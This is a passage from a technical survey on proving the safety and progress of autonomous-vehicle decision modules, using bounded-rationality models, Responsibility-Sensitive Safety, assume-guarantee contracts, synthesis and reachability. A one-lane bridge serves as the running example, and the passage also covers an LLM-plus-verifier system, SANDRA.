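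*ReWAM* (2026) uses these levels in driving because solving for a joint equilibrium would take too long on the road.

Suppose that level-0 drivers always go at the bridge. Among the higher levels, odd levels then wait and even levels go, as they did when level 0 tossed a coin. If A knows B's level, it can act one level higher, and both cars get across safely. If A doesn't know B's level, two level-2 cars may meet and collide. Two level-1 cars both wait because each expects the other to go, and if they keep that expectation after seeing it fail, they wait forever.

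A can do better by treating each level as a possible driver. Suppose that B, whatever its level, repeats its first choice for as long as both cars are at the bridge. A waits for one round. If B's level is even, B crosses in that round. If B is still there, its level is odd and it will wait again, so A can go in round two. This strategy guarantees all three properties against every level.

The wait-one-round strategy is not a level-k strategy, since those either go immediately or wait until the other car has left. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) mentions an earlier finding that the best response to a mixture of levels can fall outside the hierarchy. The paper is about how a module should switch between ready-made responses, because one designed for a particular level may do badly against another. On the bridge, the wait-one-round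 strategy does badly against itself, because two cars that both use it collide in round two.

Engineers also use level-k drivers to test vehicle controllers. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation*, Li, Oyler and colleagues (2016) simulated a three-lane motorway. Their level-0 driver brakes for the car ahead and never changes lane. They used reinforcement learning to train a level-1 driver in level-0 traffic, and then a level-2 driver in level-1 traffic. They stopped there because people in experiments rarely reason at level 3.

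The team tested two controllers. One plans for the worst that the two cars behind it might do, and the other looks two actions ahead, assuming everyone else keeps their lane and speed. In traffic with only level-0 drivers, no car entered the 6 m by 2 m safety zone around either controller's car.

Li and colleagues then mixed 10% level-0, 60% level-1 and 30% level-2 drivers, and ran 10,000 simulations of 200 seconds for each number of cars. Both controllers now had many violations. With 20 cars on the road, the controller that looks two actions ahead had a violation in 31.8% of runs, and tuning two of its settings for safety reduced this only to 27.5%. In a typical violation, two cars moved into the same lane at the same moment, which is another case of the bridge problem.

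The clean record in level-0 traffic was weak evidence of safety because level-0 drivers never change lanes. The violation rates in mixed traffic count entries into the car's safety zone, which may not involve a collision. These rates also depend on the mix of levels, which came from an experiment on human strategic thinking. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) suggests estimating the mix from recordings of real driving instead. *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019) extends this kind of testing to networks of intersections without traffic lights.

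### Drivers who usually pick the better action

Another theory supposes that B makes mistakes, but makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced this model, called quantal response, in 1995. In its usual form, which *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) also uses, B takes action a with probability

P(a) = exp(λU(a)) / Σ exp(λU(a′)),

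where U(a) is the action's expected payoff and the sum runs over all of B's actions. The number λ is the rationality parameter. At λ = 0, B chooses completely at random, and as λ grows, B comes closer to always taking its best action.

Suppose A has visibly committed to the bridge, so B gets −99 from going and 0 from waiting. B then goes with probability 1/(1 + e^(99λ)), which is about 0.00005 if λ is 0.1 and about 0.007 if λ is 0.05. Halving λ makes a collision about 140 times as likely. With λ at 0.05, A has a roughly even chance of a collision within 100 such encounters.

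No finite value of λ brings the probability down to zero, because the exponential function is always positive. Every action B could physically take remains possible, so the model assigns probabilities to the strategies in Ω but doesn't remove the harmful ones. It can support a claim such as "the risk is below one in ten thousand", but it can't prove that A never collides after committing itself.

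The same mistakes help with progress. Suppose A waits until B has left. A perfectly rational B that wrongly expected A to go might wait forever. At λ = 0.1, however, B goes in each round with probability at least 0.00005, because its expected payoff from going is at least −99 even if it is certain that A will go. B therefore eventually leaves with probability 1, and A then crosses with no risk of a collision. The wait could average up to about 20,000 rounds, but it averages about two if B knows that A is waiting.

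If both cars choose this way and correctly expect each other's probabilities, they are in a quantal response equilibrium. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) lists a unique equilibrium as a benefit of bounded rationality, which would remove the problem of choosing between equilibria. On the bridge, there are still three equilibria at λ = 0.1 but only one at λ = 0.05, where each car goes with probability 0.24. If the cars keep choosing with that probability until at least one goes, about one encounter in seven ends in a collision.

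The value of λ also means little without the payoffs used to estimate it, since doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* fits λ to language models playing a bluffing game. The payoffs used for the fit include a bonus for bluffing that the actual game does not include, so the paper warns against reading the result as the models' rationality in that game. Applying quantal response to traffic simulation also requires a choice of payoffs, and *EvoQRE* (2026) uses each driver's expected long-run payoff in place of U.

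### Drivers with limited memory

In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman measures the complexity of a strategy by the number of states in the smallest finite automaton that can carry it out. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states, one of which is its starting state. Its current state determines its action, and that state and the other players' actions together determine its next state.

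If B has three states and a fixed starting state, there are 5,832 possible machines. Each state has one of two actions, which gives 2³ = 8 possibilities, and a next state for each of A's two actions, which gives 3⁶ = 729. Many of these machines behave identically, so there are fewer different strategies.

In the bridge example, a limit on B's memory is enough for a proof. Suppose A knows that B has at most n states. A waits for n rounds and, if B is still there, crosses in the next round.

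1. While both cars are waiting, B sees the same action from A in every round, so its next state depends only on its current one.
2. In n + 1 rounds, a machine with n states must be in some state twice, and from the first repetition on it goes round in a loop.
3. B's state in round n + 1 is therefore one that it has already been in. B waited in that state before, so it waits again.

A crosses safely, and the proof does not depend on B's goals or on what B expects A to do. The proof does not show that B ever crosses, because the list also includes a machine whose only action is Wait.

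The proof fails if B has even one more state than A assumed. A machine with n + 1 states can wait for n rounds and then go, which is what A does. Two cars with this module would collide, because each has one more state than the other assumes.

In longer interactions, A may want the best response to B's machine, not just a safe one. If A knows the machine, it can plan as if B were part of the physical world, because B's state changes in a known way. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves a similar result for opponents that remember only the last κ rounds. Against them, A has a best response that also depends only on the last κ rounds, so remembering more would not raise A's payoff.

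Finding a best response can still take a lot of computation. *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games* (Gilboa, 1988) shows that a program can find one in polynomial time if it knows the opponents' machines and the number of players is fixed, but that the problem is hard otherwise. *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games* (Ben-Porath, 1990) shows that when a player is unsure which machine it faces, the problem is hard in general, but can be solved in polynomial time if the player knows in advance how many machines are possible, for example because the opponent's machine has a limited size.

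A has to find out which machine B is before it can use the best response to that machine, and finding out can be dangerous. Suppose A and B meet for one round every morning, and B is one of two machines. The first always waits. The second waits until A first goes, then goes every morning after that. They behave identically as long as A waits, so A can tell them apart only by going. If B is the second machine, A gets across that morning but can never safely go again. If A takes that crossing as a sign that B always waits and goes again the next morning, they collide.

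A module can limit how often its forecasts are wrong. If A always forecasts the action that most of the machines still on its list would take, each wrong forecast removes at least half of them. If the list starts with 5,832 machines, A can be wrong at most 12 times. Twelve errors might be acceptable in a card game, but on the bridge any one of them could cause a crash.

When a wrong guess does little harm, having more memory is an advantage. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (2020) studies a repeated matching game like the contest on the two-lane bridge. An automaton with roughly 2ⁿ states can beat every automaton with n states. So although no predictor can win this contest against an opponent that can copy it, A can beat a more limited B, but needs far more memory than B to do so.

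Memory limits can also change which outcomes rational players reach. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, perfectly rational players defect from the start. Both will defect in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first. Neyman (1985), in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, shows that limits on complexity, even very large ones, can make cooperation rational. A player modelled as a machine with too few states to count the rounds cannot wait until the last one to defect. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite automata play the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, studies the game without a last round, with players who care first about their average payoff and then prefer machines with fewer states. Cooperation cannot be a solution in that model. So assuming that the other drivers have limited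 memory isn't enough for a designer to conclude that they will take turns.

### Drivers with limited computing power

*(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) distinguishes several ways an agent can fall short of perfect rationality. An agent with calculative rationality would eventually find the best action but may find it too late. A boundedly optimal agent does at least as well as any other agent with the same computing resources. Simon's boundedly rational agent takes the first option that is good enough.

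These drivers can cause different problems at a bridge. One who finds the right answer ten seconds late may already have caused a crash, and one who thinks a payoff of 0 is good enough may wait forever.

Cryptographers prove safety by assuming a limit on their opponents' computing power. A digital signature, for example, is a number that only the holder of a secret key should be able to produce. A typical security proof shows that anyone who could forge signatures could also solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. An opponent within the limit has a negligible chance of forging a signature, whatever it tries. The proof works because the harmful act itself requires an infeasible computation.

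An upper limit on reasoning removes from Ω only the strategies that exceed it, so every harmful strategy within the limit remains. Hitting another car on the bridge requires almost no computation, because a machine that always goes needs only one state and fits within any limit on memory or computing power. This suggests that limits on reasoning provide safety only where causing harm requires reasoning.

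The memory proof is consistent with this, because A's safety on the bridge depended on its timing. A chose its moment so that B could hit it only by waiting for n rounds and then going, which takes n + 1 states. If A had gone in round one, the one-state machine would have hit it. A designer can therefore sometimes arrange things so that causing harm takes more reasoning than the other agents have.

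Level-k and quantal response models also seem to provide safety without making harm difficult. They do so by assuming that B reasons at least well enough to avoid some mistakes. A level-1 driver must work out that a level-0 driver will go, and the risk of 0.00005 holds only if λ is at least 0.1. If the only assumption is that λ is at most 0.1, λ may be zero, and B then drives at a committed A half the time.

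A can also make itself hard to hit by choosing its moment at random. If the choices are truly random, the earlier worst-case strategy keeps the risk at or below p however powerful B's computer is. If A generates its random numbers with a program, this bound holds only if B cannot compute the next number, so a limit on B's computing power helps. B could still hit A by luck, and limiting B's reasoning does not remove that risk.

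### Noticing when a person stops fitting the model

A robot can vary how much it trusts its model of a person over time. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) use the quantal response formula to model a person walking through a room, with β in place of λ. They treat β as a measure of how well the model currently fits the person. Someone who walks round a puddle that the robot can't see is behaving sensibly, but the robot's predictions of their path have become unreliable.

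The robot keeps a probability b(β) for each of about ten values of β. After it sees the person take action u in state x, it applies Bayes' rule:

b_new(β) = P(u | x, β) b(β) / Σ P(u | x, β′) b(β′),

where the sum runs over all the values β′. Suppose there are only two values, and a sidestep has probability 0.02 under the high one and 0.2 under the low one. A robot that starts with 90% confidence in the high value drops to 47% after one sidestep and 8% after two. Its predictions then spread over a wider area, and it keeps further away. Between observations, the robot also evens out its probabilities slightly, so that old evidence counts for less.

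Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter, a small four-rotor drone. They compared the adaptive method with two versions that kept β fixed, one at a high value and one at a low value.

- When people walked straight to a goal that the robot knew about, all three methods did about equally well.
- When people avoided a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance. The other two came closer to the person and took longer to reach their goal.
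- When people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive robot was several seconds faster.

The planner rejects any point on a path where the predicted probability of a collision is above 1%, but the risk over the whole path can be higher. Fisac and colleagues estimate the whole path's risk as the highest risk at any single moment, and acknowledge that this "will err on the side of optimism". If ten moments each carry a 1% risk, the total could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. They argue that the robot reduces the danger by replanning as new observations arrive. These figures also depend on the model of the person, which assumes the person does not react to the robot.

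*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to cars whose drivers do react. The robot car jointly updates its beliefs about whether the human is leading or following and how well the model fits. It discards trajectories that the human is very unlikely to take and runs a worst-case reachability analysis against the rest. If the human stops fitting the model, the car considers the discarded trajectories again, and its safety filter approaches the ordinary worst-case filter.

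Tian and colleagues compared this adaptive filter with the full worst-case filter in simulation. Their override rate is the share of time that the filter takes control from the planner.

| Simulated human | Roundabout: worst-case filter | Roundabout: adaptive filter | Motorway: worst-case filter | Motorway: adaptive filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
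| Distracted, ignores the robot | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

No collisions occurred in any of these tests, but each consisted of only 20 interactions. By the statistical test described earlier, 20 interactions without a collision show with 95% confidence only that the probability of a collision is below about 14%.

The roundabout tests with parts of the method removed are more informative. Without the estimate of how well the model fits, the robot collided with the distracted driver in 25% of interactions. A version that kept the estimate but used a model in which humans ignore the robot had no collisions, but this version overrode the planner almost as often as the worst-case filter did, even when the human was willing to make room.

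Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded interactions between real cars. The adaptive filter flagged fewer of them as unsafe than the worst-case filter did, although human drivers still broke its limits.

The adaptive filter can protect the robot only if evidence that the model of B is wrong arrives early enough. In the earlier bridge example, once A is three squares away at speed 3, it can no longer stop in time if B blocks the entrance. A filter that ruled out that move by B might have let A get into this position. When B then drives onto the bridge, the filter correctly restores the discarded action, but too late for A to stop. B may have behaved exactly as the model predicted until then, so A would have had no earlier evidence of the error.

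### Opponents who are rational only some of the time

Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, allows for sudden departures from rationality without requiring any evidence of them beforehand. In the version that protects A, B behaves rationally with probability 1 − ε and harms A as much as possible with probability ε. B's strategy is

σ_B = (1 − ε)ρ + ετ,

where ρ is a best response to A's strategy and τ is the strategy that gives A the lowest payoff. A's strategy has to be a best response to this mixture. With ε = 0, this is a Nash equilibrium, and with ε = 1, A plays a maximin strategy. Ganzfried proves that a safe equilibrium exists for every value of ε and any number of players. For any fixed ε below 1, computing one is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium.

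Ganzfried's main example is also a one-lane bridge, but a crash gives each driver −10, and when only one driver yields, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If ε is at most 0.1, the mixed Nash strategy, which yields with probability 0.9, is still a safe equilibrium strategy. Above 0.1, the driver should always yield. With the crash payoff of −99 used here, the threshold falls to 0.01. In other games, the change is less abrupt. For example, when a defender chooses which of three targets to guard, values of ε between 0.314 and 0.569 lead to a strategy that is neither a Nash strategy nor a maximin one.

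Ganzfried's exact program solves two-player games with up to 20 actions per player in less than a second on average, but takes nearly eight minutes for three-player games with five actions per player. A faster approximate method handles larger games, but with some error.

Like Tennenholtz's guarantees, a safe equilibrium protects only A's average payoff. On the bridge, if ε is below 1%, A going and a rational B waiting is still a safe equilibrium, and A then collides with probability ε. A waiting and a rational B going is also a safe equilibrium, so the equilibrium selection problem remains.

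The designer also has to choose ε. Ganzfried points out that it should cover reckless or confused drivers and also opponents who might have different payoffs from the ones A assumes or be playing a different Nash equilibrium. When two strangers meet at the bridge with nothing to indicate who goes first, the probability that they are playing different equilibria could be as high as one half, so A should wait.

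## What can be proved if limits are set on behaviour instead of reasoning?

A model of how B reasons helps a proof only by ruling out some of B's actions. Designers can instead rule out those actions directly by assuming a limit on B's behaviour, as the ground-robot proofs did with a top speed for obstacles. Such a proof holds for any agent that stays within the limit, whether it is a brilliant person, a drunk person or a computer program.

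### Assume-guarantee contracts

An assume-guarantee contract pairs an assumption α about the environment with a guarantee γ that the agent gives as long as α holds. An agent fulfils the contract if every run it can produce satisfies α → γ ("α implies γ"). A run in which other agents break α therefore does not violate the contract.

Contracts allow engineers to prove properties of one car at a time and then combine the results. Suppose each car's contract guarantees that it will never brake harder than 8 m/s², assuming the other cars keep to the same limit. The guarantees depend on each other, but this circular reasoning is valid for safety. If every car has kept to the limit so far, every assumption has held so far, so every car will also keep to the limit in the next step.

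Contracts that depend on each other in a circle don't guarantee progress. If two cars each wait for the other to leave the bridge, both fulfil the contract "if the other car eventually goes, I eventually cross". But they wait forever, and there is no moment at which anything first goes wrong.

### A provably safe following distance

The best-known contract of this kind for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driver-assistance technology company, proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They begin by arguing that a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that a car has less than one fatal accident per billion hours, and would have to start again after every change to the planning software. Simulation doesn't solve this, because even a simulator that correctly predicts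 one driving program's accident rate may be wrong about a new program, which could do something odd that confuses real drivers but not simulated ones.

A car surrounded by other cars cannot rule out every collision, so the goal of RSS is a car that never causes an accident, with "cause" defined by formal rules.

The simplest case is a single lane in which nobody reverses. Our car drives at speed v behind a car with speed v′. In the worst case, the lead car suddenly brakes at b′, the hardest rate that the contract allows. Our car accelerates at a for its whole response time ρ and only then brakes, at a rate of at least b. The gap it needs is

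d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − v′²/2b′,

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance our car covers before it reacts and the third is its braking distance. The last term is the distance the lead car covers while it brakes.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, and our car has a response time of 0.5 s, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The lead car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. Our car covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s before it reacts, then needs another 55.125 m to stop. The lead car covers at least 25 m before it stops, so the gap has to be about 40.4 m.

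If the lead car could stop dead, our car would need 65.4 m, so the limit on braking saves 25 m. With cars 5 m long, all driving at 20 m/s and at the minimum distance, a lane carries about 1,590 cars an hour with the assumption and 1,020 without it. (The earlier passive safety formula, which also allows for the lead car coming back towards ours at 20 m/s, would require about 180 m.)

If b is smaller than b′, we only need to compare where the two cars stop. Once the cars have the same speed, the lead car slows faster than ours, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

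RSS calls a situation dangerous when the gap is smaller than d, and prescribes a "proper response". For ρ seconds our car may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that it must brake at b or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car must not set off while the situation is dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following these rules never hits the car in front:

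1. The situation is safe when our car first sets off, because the rules forbid it to set off otherwise.
2. Before any collision, the gap must first become dangerous. At that moment our car still has just enough room to respond and stop, whatever the lead car does within its limit.
3. The danger ends either with a safe gap or with our car at a standstill. In the second case it waits for a safe gap before it moves. Either way, the argument starts again from a safe situation.

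Braking is the car's backup plan here, and the rules make sure that it is always still available.

The proof depends on the lead car braking at no more than 8 m/s². If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead, it stops after 20 m, and in the worst case our car runs into it at about 6.3 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that our car cannot know exactly how hard the car in front can brake. A larger b′ makes such surprises rarer but the driving more timid. They argue that regulators should choose the values, which could differ between human and robotic drivers and between dry and icy roads.

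IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, covers part of that task. For a set of common traffic scenarios, it lists what a safety model must make assumptions about, such as how hard other road users may brake and how long they may take to respond. It does not set the numerical limits.

### Side roads, hidden cars and blame

On a road with several lanes, two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. RSS defines a safe sideways distance in the same way as a safe lengthwise distance. The cars have to stop drifting towards each other if the sideways distance was safe just before the danger began, and brake if the lengthwise distance was safe.

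Under RSS, a car works out its response to each neighbour separately and then obeys the strictest limit. This avoids the rapid growth in joint actions described earlier, and it works because the responses never contradict one another. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time, and the proof would have to treat all the cars together.

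Where roads cross, the RSS rules depend on which road has priority. A car without priority must be able to stop before the crossing, and the other may drive on. But RSS also includes the rule that "right of way is given, not taken", so a car with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction after its light has turned red, if there is enough room to do so.

RSS also needs assumptions about hidden cars. A driver edging out from behind a building could never join the main road if they had to allow for an unseen car coming at any speed, so RSS lets the driver assume a limit on the speed of unseen cars. Our car may also assume that the car in front keeps a safe distance from whatever is in front of *it*. If that car doesn't, and swerves at the last moment to reveal a stationary one, our car may be unable to avoid a crash.

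In RSS, an agent is responsible for an accident if it failed to make the proper response. A car that follows the rules is therefore never responsible, but this is true by definition and doesn't show that the car will avoid collisions. The substantive theorem is that if *all* road users follow the rules, there are no collisions. So if two cars collide and nothing was hidden, at least one road user broke the rules. In the case of the swerving car, the car that broke the rules has driven away, and neither of the two that collided need be responsible.

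When safety is defined by responsibility, the proof excludes only accidents for which the car is responsible. Suppose a pedestrian facing a red light steps into the road when a car with a green light is too close to stop. RSS does not hold the car responsible, so the car may drive at normal speed past people waiting at the kerb. However, if another agent fails to respond properly, a further rule requires the car to try to avoid the accident when it can do so without endangering anyone else. Success is not guaranteed, because the car plans the evasive manoeuvre on the assumption that the other agent will carry on roughly as before.

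### Progress needs the others to leave room

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want RSS to be useful as well as safe. They reject, for example, a rule that a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust, because such a car would hold up traffic. But usefulness is a design aim, and the collision theorem does not cover it. Cai correctly objects that RSS does not guarantee progress, since a car that stays parked obeys every rule. At the bridge, where neither car has priority, both would have to brake, and no rule requires either to move again.

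In *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (2022), Hasuo and colleagues extended RSS to cover reaching a goal through a sequence of manoeuvres, such as changing lanes and then stopping on the hard shoulder. For each manoeuvre, they prove that if a stated condition holds at the start, the car reaches the manoeuvre's goal and stays safe on the way. The goal of one manoeuvre has to satisfy the starting condition of the next, so the proofs combine into a proof for the whole sequence. They write these proofs in differential Floyd–Hoare logic. In *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (2026), Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues describe it as an adaptation to RSS that descends from differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that control continuous motion.

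A guarantee of this kind applies only once the first starting condition holds. If that condition includes a large enough gap in the next lane, other drivers can keep it from ever holding by never leaving one. Limits on speed and braking do not prevent this, because a driver can block a road while obeying all of them. Proving progress requires a different kind of assumption, that other drivers eventually leave room.

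To prove that A crosses the bridge, it is enough to assume that B goes within three rounds if A keeps waiting. A waits until B has left and then goes, so A crosses by round four at the latest. The assumption concerns B's behaviour rather than its goals or beliefs, and A needs it only for progress.

Another module could wait for three rounds and then go in round four, whether or not B has left. It does just as well under the assumption, but if B takes four rounds to decide, the cars collide. The two modules are equally good under a contract of the form α → γ, because the contract places no requirement on runs in which α fails.

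### Again and again: the GR(1) form

Many agents have goals that never end, such as a delivery robot that has to keep serving every floor. The usual contract for a program that constructs their strategies has the GR(1) form, which already appeared in rational verification. The name is short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1", and the core of the contract is

(□◇α₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇αₘ) → (□◇γ₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇γₙ),

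where ∧ means "and", and □◇ means "again and again, without end". If each assumption comes true infinitely often, so must each guarantee. Engineers can add conditions on the starting state and on single steps, such as "no collision".

Suppose A and B both live near the bridge and keep returning to it, and that B, when away, needs at least one round to come back. Let α be "a round begins with B away from the bridge" and let γ be "A crosses". A fulfils the contract by going only in rounds that begin with B away.

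Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar showed in 2006 that a computer can find such strategies, or establish that none exists, in time polynomial in the number of states. The strategy works on the guarantees in rotation, starting again with γ₁ once it has achieved γₙ. The algorithm accepts a state if, from there, the module can do one of these things whatever the environment does:

- reach the current guarantee, in a state from which it can go on to the next;
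- get one step closer to it;
- stay among accepted states where one of the assumptions is false, for as long as the environment does not make it true.

The last option is there because A must be allowed to wait if B never leaves. But the algorithm does not check which agent keeps the assumption false.

### When a module breaks its own assumption

If A can also park across its own end of the bridge, it can trap B on the bridge, which makes "B is away again and again" false. The contract α → γ is then true, although neither car ever crosses. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. A program that searches for any strategy that fulfils the contract may return this one, because it fulfils the contract as well as any other.

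The remedy mentioned earlier, from *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* by Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, is to accept only assumptions that the environment can always keep. If A can block the exit, B can't always keep the assumption "B leaves again and again". The designer can replace it with "if the exit is clear for long enough, B leaves", which B can always keep, even if A parks across the exit forever. The module that parks A there no longer fulfils the contract, because the assumption holds and the module still doesn't get A across.

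Chatterjee and colleagues also show how a computer can propose assumptions when a specification is impossible to meet without them. Their method first forbids as few of the environment's moves as possible. It then picks some of the remaining moves and requires the environment to take them eventually if it keeps getting the chance. For the bridge, one such requirement could be that B eventually goes if it keeps getting the chance. Finding the smallest set of these requirements is computationally hard, so they settle for a set from which no single requirement can be dropped.

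Even a fair assumption doesn't specify what a module should do when the others break it. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem and colleagues say that a module should be correct when the assumption holds, do what it can for its guarantees after the assumption fails, keep trying even where it cannot force success, and help the others keep the assumption. They argue that each method they reviewed falls short on at least one of these requirements. For a car, much of the remedy is again to make only progress depend on the stronger assumption.

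RSS partly guards against the trap by holding each car to the limits it assumes of others. Our car assumes that the car ahead will not brake harder than b′, so it must not brake harder than b′ when another car is behind it. It also must not cut in recklessly or create situations that others may assume will not occur.

### Keeping every later goal within reach

A proof of both safety and progress also has to show that reaching one goal doesn't make the next impossible. A car that overtakes just before a junction may then be unable to stop at the line. *Reachability-based Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (Ahn, Berntorp and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with a module that decides when a car should change lanes, stop or cross a junction.

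They assume that other drivers behave "non-cooperatively yet rationally". This sounds like a theory of reasoning, but the proof uses it only as a list of limits on behaviour:

- Other drivers do not try to cause collisions, although they make no special effort to avoid one if our car does something improper.
- The driver behind keeps a safe distance.
- Drivers in the next lane do not swerve into ours without warning.
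- The lead car's acceleration and braking stay within known limits, and our car can brake at least as hard. (RSS allows the lead car to have the better brakes, and makes up for it with a longer gap.)

The method works backwards from the destination. It computes all the states from which our car can reach the last goal, then shrinks the goal before it to the part that lies inside this set, and so on back to the present. The car can therefore reach the next goal from any state in a shrunken one. In one simulated run, the module allowed a lane change because the car could still stop at the junction afterwards.

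For safety, the module avoids the "capture set", which contains every state from which the lead car could force a collision. One calculation of the cars' stopping distances gives the boundary of this set, because the worst case is that both cars brake as hard as they can. The large grid of states described earlier isn't needed.

Ahn and colleagues prove that the car can always avoid collisions and reach either the next goal on its route or a goal on a backup route. The proof assumes that at least one of the two routes is always feasible, or that the navigation system can find another. This again assumes that the others leave room, but across the whole road network. The assumption is much easier to satisfy in a city with many streets than at a bridge with no alternative route.

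In a test of the module, three small car-like robots drove on a figure-of-eight track with two lanes and a junction. One robot ran the module and drove at up to 0.4 m/s. Over 600 seconds, it changed lanes, queued and crossed the junction without a conflict, despite communication delays of up to 0.3 seconds. In the simulations, each decision took at most 8 milliseconds.

These tests show that the method runs fast enough and tolerates imperfect hardware. They provide little evidence for the assumptions about other drivers, because the team had programmed the other two robots to stop at the junction for a fixed time and move on once it was clear. The test robot always yielded at the junction, so a robot that broke down at a stop line could have kept it waiting indefinitely.

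### When nobody has modelled the module's own reasoning either

Limits on behaviour can also replace a model of how our own car makes decisions. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) splits the decision-making module into two parts. One part, which may be any algorithm, requests an acceleration. The other is a safety filter that replaces unsafe requests. Safety here means that the car never exceeds a critical speed at or beyond a critical position. For a car approaching an occupied bridge, the critical speed would be zero and the critical position would be the entrance.

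In the proofs, the first part can pick any acceleration between two limits, so the engineers can replace the algorithm without redoing the proof as long as the new one stays within those limits. Selvaraj and colleagues proved five versions of the module safe with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover from the same family as the one used for the ground-robot proofs. They report that small changes in the decision logic created new dangerous cases, which they found while attempting the proofs.

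Guarantees can hold vacuously here too. The logic excludes every run that fails an assumption, so an assumption that no run can meet leaves no runs to check, just as an empty Ω does.

SANDRA, a system from the Technical University of Munich, applies this division of labour to a large language model. Such models can describe a traffic scene and suggest what to do, but they sometimes invent facts and have a poor grasp of how cars move. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SANDRA*, therefore let the language model propose actions and leave the checking to other software:

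1. A program describes the road, our car and the surrounding traffic in words.
2. The language model ranks a few pairs of actions, such as "decelerate" and "follow the lane".
3. The software translates each pair into temporal logic. "Stop", for example, becomes "eventually the car stands still and remains so". It can add traffic rules in the same notation.
4. Starting with the highest-ranked pair, it computes where the car could be at each moment while obeying the formula and avoiding the predicted positions of other vehicles.
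5. The car carries out the first pair for which this set never becomes empty. If there is none, it follows a fail-safe plan that the system has computed in parallel, such as braking to a standstill.

The strength of the check depends on how step 4 predicts the movement of other vehicles. The software can predict either each vehicle's most likely path or every position the vehicle could reach within set limits. Only the second method supports a guarantee against behaviour that is possible but unlikely.

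In one example, a car approaches a junction in a German town at 7.7 m/s, and its user has asked it to drive faster. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, first suggests accelerating into the right-hand lane. Another vehicle is in the way, and the car would run out of safe positions after 2.4 seconds, so the software rejects the suggestion. It also rejects the second suggestion, to change lanes at a steady speed. It accepts the third, to slow down and stay in the lane, even when it accounts for every position the other vehicles could reach.

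It fails when the software adds three German traffic rules. The car is too fast to keep the legally required distance without braking abruptly, and another rule forbids abrupt braking without a reason. The fail-safe plan then brings the car to a stop. Clashes like this were the first difficulty on Cai's list. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) report that they are common in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, a survey of methods for lawful automated driving. They add that translating an entire traffic code into logic takes a lot of work, so researchers usually start with a small set of its rules. Any guarantee of lawful driving covers only those rules.

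Lin and colleagues tested the system on 800 recorded urban scenes. On average, at least one of GPT-4o's top three suggestions passed the check in 99.8% of scenes. This figure measures how often the language model offers a usable suggestion, not a guarantee of safety. The check used the paths other vehicles took in the recordings, which a car on the road cannot know in advance, and it left out the traffic rules.

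Passing the check also does not prove that a safe path exists. Computing the exact set of positions open to the car is generally infeasible, so the software computes a somewhat larger set. If the larger set is empty, the action is impossible, but if it isn't, the exact set may still be empty. The guarantee therefore rests on the fail-safe plan, which ensures that the car can stop safely as long as the other vehicles stay within the assumed traffic rules and physical limits. It does not ensure that the car will reach its destination.

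## What can be proved if everyone follows the same protocol?

Limits on speed and braking can keep A from crashing, but they don't stop other drivers from blocking its way. Designers can rule out blocking too if they write the rules for every agent, because Ω then contains only strategies that obey those rules. Cai reaches this idea through the example of the car with debris in its lane, where both cars could act sensibly on their expectations and still collide. Cai suggests the easiest remedies are for drivers to announce what they are about to do, or for all self-driving cars to share a convention for such situations.

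### Traffic laws for robots

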